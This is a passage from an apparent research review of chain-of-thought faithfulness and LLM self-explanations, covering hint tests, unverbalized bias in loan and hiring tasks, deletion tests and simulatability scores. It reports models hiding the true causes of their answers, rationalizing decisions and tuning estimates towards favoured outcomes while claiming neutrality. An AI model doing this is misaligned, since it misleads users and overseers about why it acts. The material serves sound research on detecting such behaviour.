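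The choice of classifier also changes how models rank. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first with the panel, at 98.9%, and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B, from the research institute AI2, ranked ninth with the panel and third with Sonnet. R1 scored 94.8% with the panel and 74.8% with Sonnet, while Anthropic had published a figure of 39%. Comparing mention rates from two papers is not very informative unless both used the same classifier. Comparisons within one experiment, such as between simple and coded hints, are safer, though a classifier may still be more lenient towards one kind of hint than another.

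### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

The hint experiments put the answer in the question, which a critic could call unrealistic. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for omitted causes without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes/no comparisons, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and asked 15 models each question ten times. In each pair, the correct answer to one question is Yes and to the other is No.

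When asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered No in 198 of 200 runs. When the places were swapped, the correct answer became Yes, but the model still answered No in 126 of 200 runs. In the published example, it did not compare hemispheres and instead argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In other cases, a model gave the same film two different release dates, depending on which one supported its answer.

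Occasional contradictions could occur by chance, so the researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it met three strict criteria. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards Yes or No by at least 5 points across all questions of the same type, and the question it got wrong more often had to be the one where that leaning favoured the wrong answer. By these criteria, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37% for DeepSeek R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a small reasoning budget, had two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%. A larger budget raised its rate slightly. On some questions that the model had declined to answer for lack of information with the small budget, it now wrote a longer trace and invented reasons for Yes or No.

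The omitted cause here is the leaning towards Yes or No, which the researchers inferred instead of planting. A different wording might lead a model to recall different facts, and a model whose answers did follow from those facts could also contradict itself. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that they have not settled the direction of causality. To support their reading, they note that some models keep their facts fixed for one question and alter them for the other. They also detected part of the leaning in the model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning.

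Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, shows a related pattern in one task from *Value Leakage* (2026). The model estimates a quantity, and one side of a numerical threshold is the "good" outcome. In its traces, it frequently reaches an estimate on the bad side and then revises its assumptions until the figure lands on the good side. The raw traces almost always include a stated intention to be unbiased, so such a statement is weak evidence that the estimate was neutral. Summaries of the traces, which are usually all a user can see, are sometimes less committal.

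A model's answer can change while its stated reasoning stays nearly the same. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) collected cases in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under two experimental conditions, and found that the step-by-step reasoning remained highly similar. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o showed a statistically significant change in reasoning when its answer changed. If nearly the same reasoning precedes both a Yes and a No, it cannot explain why the model gave one instead of the other.

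### One sentence about religion in a loan application

All these tests require a researcher to suspect a particular cause in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They applied their method to seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on three tasks: choosing candidates to interview (1,336 cases), approving loans (2,500) and admitting students to university (1,500). They call an unmentioned cause an "unverbalized bias", using "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair.

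The definition has two conditions. For a concept such as religious affiliation, a language model writes two versions of each case, one that promotes the concept and one that diminishes it, and the model under test decides on both. The concept meets the first condition if decisions flip between versions significantly more often in one direction than in the other. It meets the second if the model cites the concept as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped cases. Dismissing the concept as "not a factor" counts as citing it, but only repeating a fact from the application does not.

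McNemar's test supplies the standard of significance for the first condition. It ignores every case in which both versions received the same decision. If b cases flip in one direction and c in the other, the usual form of the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

When a concept has no effect, b and c should be about equal. A large value means chance is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The method tests many concepts, and some would pass by luck, so it divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of concepts.

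The paper's main example is Claude Sonnet 4 on the loan task. Two versions of an application have identical finances and differ only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejects one, describing its debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and approves the other, saying that creditworthiness outweighs the same ratio. It doesn't give religion as a reason in either reply. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where changing the religion changed the decision.

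A gap of 3.7 points in 2,500 applications is a net difference of about 92 decisions. Together with the reported p-value of roughly 9 in 10 million, this implies roughly 350 flips in total, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. Religion clearly shifts the overall pattern, but many individual flips were probably not caused by it, because each version of an application got only one reply and small changes of wording can flip a close decision. The pair in the paper's example may be one of these flips. The 12.4% mention rate is also hard to interpret, because a reply that omits religion is not unfaithful if religion made no difference to that decision. If only about 92 flips were due to religion, and all of the 43 or so mentions fell among them, the mention rate for those flips would be nearly half.

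In hiring, five of the seven models favoured female candidates and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, without giving these as reasons. Most effects in hiring were 3 to 5 percentage points. In the loan task, both of Google's Gemma models favoured applications in a formal tone, and three models favoured applicants with proficient English.

Most of the concepts left off the list were excluded because the models cited them. On the loan task, the check for mentions screened out 97% of concepts for one model, QwQ-32B. This is partly reassuring, since the explanations cover most of what a reader would think to ask about. But the method drops concepts that a model routinely cites before testing whether they have any effect, so the 97% may include reasons that sound relevant but had no effect on the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast cited demographic details far more often than the other models,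 sometimes only to call them irrelevant to the loan. Those remarks count as mentions under the definition, even if the detail did affect the decision.

The researchers tested the method by instructing a Gemma model to favour certain concepts. When the instruction also told the model to conceal the preference, the method detected it in 85% of cases. When the preference was open, the method correctly left it off the list every time. The language model that checked for mentions agreed with human judgments in 84% of 100 sampled replies. It erred towards finding mentions that people did not see, which would make the list too short.

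An edit meant to change one concept can introduce others, and the researchers discarded 42% of candidate concepts for that reason. The method also finds only the causes that a language model proposes. All three tasks have yes-or-no answers, but Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the same comparison could work for recommendations if the tester counts a different outcome. For moisturizers, the tester could count how often the assistant names CeraVe with and without one extra sentence.

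### Deleting the written reasoning

An explanation may cite a reason that made no difference. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested for this by cutting a model's written reasoning short after each sentence and asking the model to answer from what was left. If the later sentences never change the answer, the model may have reached it early and written the rest to justify it. The paper stresses that reasoning can come before an answer without causing it. Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the reasoning and paraphrased it, and found that how much the reasoning influenced the answer varied a great deal from task to task.

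Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, carried out deletion tests on 16 models, with up to six tasks per model. They asked each model to reason step by step and treated each sentence as a step. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of steps that reproduce the answer when the model sees only that step. A third test shuffles the steps. The overall score combines the first two:

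score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If a reply has six steps, two of which change the answer when removed and one of which is enough alone to produce it, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28. A score near 1 would mean that every step matters and none is enough alone. The table gives results for six of the models on two tasks, labelling film reviews as positive or negative and solving school mathematics problems.

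| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty also compare accuracy with and without written reasoning, and divide the results into three modes. In "genuine reasoning", writing the steps improves accuracy and individual steps matter. In "decoration", neither is true. In "scaffolding", writing the steps improves accuracy but individual steps rarely matter. Kimi-K2.5 fits this third mode on mathematics. It got 2% of problems right when it had to answer at once and 96% when it could reason in writing, yet removing any one step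 almost never changed the answer. A reader therefore can't identify a particular sentence as the reason for the answer.

Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high scores of o4-mini and R1 to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Part of their argument is circular. xAI has not disclosed how it trained the reasoning version of Grok-4. They classified that model as lacking this training because of how it behaved, then used its low score as evidence that the training makes the difference.

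For a reply with n steps, the protocol runs the model 2n + 3 times, but none of these runs shows it the complete reasoning in the original order. Without that control, a tester cannot tell how often the answer would change just because the question is in a different format. The concern is greatest for o4-mini, whose verdict on film reviews changed in 91% of the shuffling tests even though no sentence had been removed. The program that extracts answers can also distort the results. On a task that involved sorting news stories by topic, an error in this program gave Claude Opus a necessity of 73%, which fell to 3.5% after the error was corrected.

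### Whether a model can replace a missing step

As with erasure tests, an unchanged answer does not prove that the deleted step had no effect on the original answer. Another sentence may contain the same information, or the model may work the step out again. Basu and Chakraborty's prompts make both easier because they include the original question along with the remaining steps. In one example, GPT-5.4 wrote five steps about a review that called a film "very, very slow", and any one of them was enough to produce "negative". But the prompt included the words "very, very slow" every time, so the sufficiency test does not show what each step contributed.

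The paper's reply to this objection gets an inequality backwards. It argues that if a model has k separate routes to the answer, each sufficient on its own, then removing a step can disrupt at most one route in k, so necessity should be no higher than 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity on film reviews was 0.1%, and the paper concludes that the model would need at least 1,000 routes, an absurd number. But if necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1/necessity, so 1,000 is the maximum number of routes, not the minimum. Two routes are enough to explain a necessity close to zero, because when a deletion blocks one, the other still leads to the answer.

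Models can also calculate without writing the calculation down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models meaningless filler tokens where their reasoning would normally go. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 61.7% to 91.7%. The extra tokens gave the model more room to compute, but none of that computation could be read in the text. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points and GPT-5.2 only 3.0. Claude's result may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers could not fix the start of its reply and had to select among its responses.

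Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that their causal interpretation fails if a model detects a missing step and compensates for it. Their results are most informative where recomputing the step should be hard or where the evidence conflicts. For mixed reviews such as "terrible acting but beautiful story", removing a step changed the answer 28% to 35% of the time in three models they had classed as decorative. The written steps seem to matter more when the answer isn't obvious from the question. A request for the best moisturizer among a dozen similar products may be closer to a mixed review than to a clear one such as "very, very slow", but nobody has run this test on such a request.

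Adding text to a trace gives a clearer result than removing it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a sentence meant to keep a particular item off the model's final list, and generated 100 answers to each question with and without it. The more extreme insertions lowered the share of answers that included the item by a median of 88 percentage points for R1 and 94 for Qwen3-235B. Milder, plausible ones lowered it by 60 and 95 points, respectively. Text in a trace can therefore affect the answer, but the sentences a model writes for itself may not have the same effect. An inserted sentence adds something new, while a sentence deleted from the model's own trace may repeat what the model could already get from the question.

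### Incomplete or unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that omission tests are too strict. They argue that because a written trace has to leave out most of a model's calculations, one that omits a hint may be incomplete without being wrong about what it includes. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* adds that sentences in a trace generally serve a purpose, and that mentioning a hint may not help the model reach its answer.

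Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models from Meta and Google. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the traces did not mention it. The researchers then ran deletion tests on the traces that omitted the hint. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. This changed one model's answer roughly 20% to 40% of the time with the professor hint, and the other models' answers usually less than 20% of the time. In another, they altered the model's weights so that it "unlearned" a single reasoning step. For two of the three models, generally at least half of the traces they could examine contained at least one step whose unlearning changed the answer. A trace can therefore omit a decisive hint and still contain reasoning that affects the answer, although one such step is weak evidence that the whole trace is faithful.

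Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models would mention the hint if given more attempts. Their measure, faithful@k, is the probability that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. With 16 attempts and the professor hint, it reached almost 90% for Google's gemma-3-4b-it and stayed below 50% for the other two models. For hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, more attempts made little difference. They interpret a rise in faithful@k with more attempts as a sign of incompleteness, and the lack of a rise as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

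Any mention rate above 0% and below 100% produces a rising curve, so the rise is weaker evidence than it seems. If 10 of 100 traces mention the hint, a random set of 16 of those traces has about an 84% chance of including at least one that does. At that rate, a shopper who reads one explanation has a 10% chance of seeing the cause. The flat curves are more informative, since they show that some influences go unmentioned however many traces are sampled.

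Omitting a minor factor from an explanation is harmless, but in the hint experiments the trace omits the factor that changed the answer. A reader who relies on the trace will therefore be wrong about what would change the answer back. Readers also can't judge whether a trace is faithful by whether its answer is correct. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compared the earlier steps that each step logically needs with the steps the model actually relies on, and found that the mismatch between the two had only a weak or inconsistent relationship with whether the answer was correct.

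Zaman and Srivastava's last experiment suggests how a trace can omit a cause and still affect the answer. They separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning, and found that a hint could influence the reasoning, and through it the answer, even when the trace never mentioned the hint. Similarly, a shopping assistant's trace might compare fragrance and price, and the comparison might affect the recommendation, even though the order of the list had determined which cream the assistant examined first.

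## Whether an explanation helps predict what the model will do

Someone who knows why a model gave an answer should be able to predict its answer to a slightly different question. Simulatability is how well an observer who reads an explanation can predict the model's output on related inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways of testing it. In forward simulation, the observer reads an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer also sees the output, then predicts the model's output for a changed input. Forward simulation is easier to pass for the wrong reason, because an explanation can reveal the answer.

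### Tests that depend on a model's failures

Mayne, Kang and colleagues chose counterfactual simulation for *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* because they expect other tests to stop working as models improve. Hint tests and searches for contradictions produce cases to examine only when the model falls for the hint or contradicts itself. Both failures should become rarer, eventually leaving too few cases to judge the explanations by, which the researchers call the vanishing signal problem. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the company wrote that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

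A prediction test can be used even when the model makes no mistakes. However capable a model is, its diagnosis should change when the symptoms change, and its explanation should help a reader predict when the diagnosis will change.

So far, the signal has weakened in some tests but not in others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave contradictory answers much less often than GPT-4o-mini, but simple hints still misled the much newer GPT-5.5.

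### How the score works

The test has five steps:

1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it reads a description of a patient and predicts whether the patient has heart disease.
2. The tester picks a similar question, such as one about a patient who differs only in age.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first question, the answer to it and the new question. It predicts how the first model will answer the new question.
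4. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation in front of it.
5. The model under test answers the new question, and the tester marks both predictions.

The score, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 78% of the time with them. It has gained 8 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 0.27. A predictor that went from 90% to 92.7% would get the same score, because it gained 2.7 of a possible 10 points. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse. If accuracy without explanations is already close to 100%, a few lucky guesses can change the score a lot.

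The result also depends on which similar questions the tester picks. Mayne and colleagues took theirs from real datasets, pairing records that differ in at most two features. They found that automated edits can produce impossible records, such as a cancer patient in her thirties who reached menopause at 40 or later. If the questions are too different, the explanation may not help predict the answer. For example, if a model's explanation is that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, a predictor still cannot tell whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That answer depends on the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't cover.

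### Eighteen models on seven datasets

The study covered 18 models from five families. It used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets: heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing, and dilemmas for self-driving cars. Every question had two possible answers. The researchers averaged the results from five predictor models.

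Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows the smallest and largest model tested in each family, or the cheaper and the more expensive one where the developer does not publish sizes. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Score | All five wrong |
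|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
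| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Mayne and colleagues call the cases in the last column, roughly 5% to 15%, highly misleading. The count does not show whether the predictors would have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car with failed brakes continue straight on, killing four men, and making it swerve, killing four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, so that continuing would kill the four women, it went against that principle and chose to swerve into the men. A preference for sparing women would account for both choices, but the explanation cited only inaction. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this question.

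The dilemmas had the lowest average score of the seven datasets, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions on the dilemmas clearly worse, with a score of −30.4%. The overall average of about a third is therefore a poor guide to whether to trust an explanation on a particular subject.

Some of the errors are due to chance, since a model that answers the same question differently between runs cannot be predicted perfectly. The researchers estimated the best possible score using a hypothetical predictor that knew each model's most common answer to every question. It would have scored 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, far above the roughly 35% achieved using the models' explanations.

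### The mixed effect of size

In the Qwen 3 family, the score rose with every increase in size, from 11.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 35.6% at 32 billion, though the last doubling or so added less than 2 points. Gemma 3 peaked at 36.5% with 4 billion parameters and scored slightly lower at 12 and 27 billion. The proprietary models showed no clear trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.8%, higher than both the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, and that size matters little above a modest level of ability.

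Extra reasoning made little difference either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved slightly when it could reason for longer, but GPT-5.2 did not. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanation in the visible answer helped predictors more than the reasoning trace did. The traces were more than five times as long on average, so the predictors may have struggled to find the relevant part.

### Models that name the change that would flip their answer

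A model can also write its own counterfactual, for instance by rewriting a film review so that it would label the new version positive instead of negative. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this correctly. Each model first labelled a film review or decided whether one sentence followed from another. It then edited the text as little as possible to reverse its own answer, and judged the edited text. The study measured faithfulness by the flip rate, the share of edited texts that received the opposite answer.

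One study tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. After controlling for task, model family and prompt, it found that the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. For film reviews, the rate averaged 4% for the smallest Llama model and 89% for the largest.

The 12 points are an average over a curve that flattens, so they may overstate how much stronger this effect of size is than the one Mayne and colleagues found. With the basic prompt, Llama's flip rate on film reviews was 80% at 8 billion parameters and 82% at 70 billion, though on the sentence task it rose from 65% to 87% over the same range. Some of the improvement among the smallest models may also be unrelated to explanation. Mayne and colleagues noticed that Qwen 3 0.6B gave almost every question in a dataset the same answer, and a model that does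 this would rarely flip, however good its edits were.

A high flip rate shows that a model can edit a text in a way that changes its own judgment of it. A competent writer could do the same by replacing every critical adjective in a review, without knowing which one had mattered. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports a similar trade-off, in which edits that succeed tend to change more than they need to. Such edits reveal little about the point at which the model's judgment changes. Kalyvas and colleagues checked that edited texts stayed close to the originals, but not whether a smaller edit would have been enough.

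In one version of the prompt, the model listed the words behind its answer before making the edit. Its edits were then usually smaller and closer to the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. But the flip rate did not consistently improve, and for the largest Qwen model on film reviews it fell from 94% to 83%. These explanations would have looked better to a reader, even though they were a worse guide to what would change the model's answer.

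### Explaining why two records match

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing. For example, "Nikon D850" and "Nikon D750" are different cameras with nearly identical names. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1-8B on ten datasets, most of them lists of products. For each answer, the model scored how much each field or word had mattered and proposed an edit intended to reverse it.

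The scores depended heavily on which of three prompts the researchers used: a plain request, a request with worked examples, or a request to reason step by step. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. The temperature was zero throughout, so random sampling does not explain the disagreement.

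To test whether the scores were faithful, Teofili and colleagues removed the highest-scoring features a few at a time and recorded how well the model still matched records. If the scores are faithful, performance drops early, so the area under the performance curve is small. For scores given to whole fields, the area was 0.15 to 0.32 for self-explanations and below 0.1 for CERTA and LEMON, two established methods that work from outside the model. The edits models proposed to whole fields reversed their answers 63% to 81% of the time, compared with 82% to 100% for CERTA and MINUN, a third outside method, which only proposes edits.

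The outside methods have a built-in advantage because their explanations come from experiments already run on the model, while a self-explanation is a forecast made without running any. MINUN edits a record until the model's answer flips, and CERTA does the same by copying in values from other records. LEMON hides features and measures the effect, which is close to what the faithfulness test itself does. It would be surprising if these methods did not do better on that test. Their drawback is that every trial edit requires another answer from the model.

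Teofili and colleagues' own method, Ellmer, uses self-explanations to decide which experiments to run:

1. The model explains its answer three times, once with each prompt.
2. Ellmer counts how often each field or word appears among the top-scoring ones and keeps the most frequent, for example five words.
3. If the scores of the selected features add up to too little, it widens the selection.
4. An outside method such as CERTA then runs its experiments on the selected features only.

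Ellmer's explanations were nearly as good as those of the full outside methods. The saving was up to tenfold according to the paper's abstract, and 10- to 100-fold according to its results section. The method works because even an unreliable self-explanation usually includes some of the right candidates, and the experiments rule out the wrong ones.

### Why the studies disagree

The favourable and unfavourable results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compare self-explanations with different things. Mayne and colleagues test whether a self-explanation is better than no explanation, while Teofili and colleagues test whether it is as good as an experiment. A self-explanation can be better than none and still be worse than an experiment. Even at the best score in Mayne and colleagues' study, nearly two-thirds of the predictors' errors remained uncorrected.

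The tests also demand different skills. In a prediction test, a vague remark about an employee's short time at the company can be enough, because the predictor fills in the rest from its own knowledge. A model that proposes an edit has to find an exact change that flips the answer, and one that scores fields has to rank them. Larger models are better at careful rewriting, which may be why size matters more for the flip rate. Removing features has the same weakness as every erasure test, because the model may still answer from the features that remain.

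Whether an explanation helps also depends on the task. Most readers know roughly which facts bear on diabetes, so a medical explanation can use familiar terms. Changing a few words in a film review is often enough to reverse the answer, while the sentence task may require changing the people or events.

### What the predictor contributes

An explanation's score also depends on which model makes the prediction. When a model's answer had stayed the same, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit, since the explanation corrects a mistake. But a confident explanation might make a predictor less likely to predict a change even if it named the wrong cause. The two strongest predictors made fewer such mistakes without explanations, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about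 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

A predictor may also barely use the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the output of simpler text classifiers. They chose cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored over 70% with no examples or explanations, apparently because the same texts were hard for both the predictor and the classifier. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's explanation listed words such as "teeth" as signs of a dentist, while another's listed words such as "Professor" as signs against one. Accuracy was 71.2% with either explanation.

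The formula subtracts the predictor's accuracy without explanations. This removes what the predictor already knew, but it does not force the predictor to use the explanations it reads. When Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", the most successful explanation was one that merely revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon".

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations helped human readers much less than they helped language models. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Mayne and colleagues' formula gives this gain a score of 0.05. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In a wider version of the test,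 explanations raised the accuracy of two language models by about 15 and 30 points. An explanation that raises a shopper's confidence but not their accuracy is worse than no explanation, because it encourages them to rely on the model more without helping them judge it.

### Predicting without the cause, and the reverse

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help as much as a model's own. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the outside model was stronger. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access.

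One case shows where the difference can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low salary, junior position, age and education. When the employee had been there longer and was better educated, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors got a model's answer right when they read its own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

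Such cases are a small part of the total, however. Across the five model families, explanations written by outside models scored 88% to 95% as high as the model's own. The gap was widest for GPT-5, where outside explanations scored 31.7% and its own scored 35.9%. The outside models could not see how the other model reached its answer, so most of the score reflects knowledge that any capable model could supply about who gets heart disease or who leaves a job. An outside explanation may still name the true cause, but a score of 30% does not establish that the model was reporting its own reasons.

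Features in real records are often correlated, which adds a further difficulty. If people with more education tend to have better-paid occupations, an explanation that cites education may predict a model's answers well even if the model actually relies on occupation. Changing one feature at a time would separate the two, but Mayne and colleagues avoided that design because it misses the combined effects of several features and can produce profiles of people who could not exist.

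An explanation may also report the cause of an answer without helping anyone predict the model's behavior. In another dilemma, where five people would die either way, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing one option arbitrarily because it had to choose. If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but it was no use for prediction. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) found a more general mismatch on BBQ, a set of questions designed to expose social stereotypes. It scored three models on causal concept faithfulness, which measures whether explanations cite the concepts that drive the answers. Their ordinary explanations scored between 0.62 and 0.78, but the normalized simulatability gain on the same questions was between 0.006 and 0.102. Explanations can apparently name roughly the right concepts without showing how strongly, or in which direction, each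 one affects the answer.

An explanation can help people predict what a model will do without faithfully describing what caused its answer, and the reverse is also true. Predictive value is therefore better treated as a separate property, which matters to anyone who has to anticipate the model's next answer.

### Beyond yes-or-no questions about tables

In Mayne and colleagues' main datasets, the prompt lists the facts of each case and the model picks one of two answers. Varying only those facts cannot reveal other causes, such as the order of a list, hidden instructions or how often a brand appears in the training text, so an explanation can omit these causes without lowering its score. Tests with only two possible answers also cannot show whether an explanation tells a reader why a model preferred one option to eleven others. Mayne and colleagues say that extending the score to freely written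 text is an open problem, and that explanations might be less faithful where a model has an incentive to misreport its reasons.

Results from less orderly settings are discouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search for unexpected behaviour in replies to open-ended prompts, many from real users. The agent then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

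The researchers then gave other models a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the five predictor models did better with explanations from Qwen3-8B or the far larger Qwen3.5-397B than with the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. They looked for unusual behaviour and mistakes, which makes explanations more likely to fail, since a model that noticed the effect of the variable names might not have made the mistake. Explanations are more likely to succeed on medical and financial records, where the relevant facts are already laid out and named. A request for a moisturizer recommendation is ordinary, but some likely causes of the answer, such as list position, are as hard to guess as the variable names.

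A tester could still turn a recommendation into a yes-or-no question by asking whether the assistant names CeraVe after a given change to the prompt. But a single reply would be a poor standard, because if the assistant names CeraVe in 60 runs out of 100, even the best possible predictor will be right only 60% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues therefore generated 30 replies to each version of a prompt. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it changed the rate by 15 or less, and they excluded edits in between. Applied to shopping, that rule would exclude a change that cut CeraVe's recommendations from 60 in 100 to 30, a drop that would matter to its manufacturer.

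## Whether a model can know and report its own reasons

In Mayne and colleagues' tests, a model's own explanations predicted its answers slightly better than another model's explanations did, which is indirect evidence of privileged access. Researchers have sought more direct evidence by planting or measuring a cause inside a model and then asking the model about it. They found that language models can report some causes of their decisions, though this ability varies greatly between tasks, and that training makes the reports more accurate. Researchers disagree about whether to call the ability introspection, which in this field means that a report draws on the model's internal states and not only on general knowledge or the prompt.

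### The sceptical argument

The case against self-explanations runs as follows:

1. A model generates an explanation by the same process as any other text.
2. That process has no record of how the model computed its answer.
3. The explanation is therefore a guess, based on general knowledge of why someone might give such an answer.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens, which is the method taught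 in schools.

The training text describes the school method many times, but nothing the model could have read described the parallel paths, which developed during training. The model's explanation also correctly justifies the answer, 95, so a reader who checked it would find no mistake. But this finding covers one model doing one kind of sum, and the tracing method relies on a simplified stand-in for the model, so its account of the two paths is approximate.

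The first premise is true but proves little. The same process also produces correct sums and translations, so it could produce an accurate explanation if the calculation behind each token can use information about the earlier decision.

The second premise is false if taken literally. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. When the model writes a token, it can draw on the activations of all earlier tokens, so the intermediate results that led to "95" or "CeraVe" are still available while it writes its reasons. If the user asks for reasons in a later message, the system can recalculate the activations from the transcript, unless a different model has taken over or the system has discarded the original reasoning. Even within one reply, however, results from the upper layers can reach only the upper layers of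 later tokens, which leaves few layers to put them into words.

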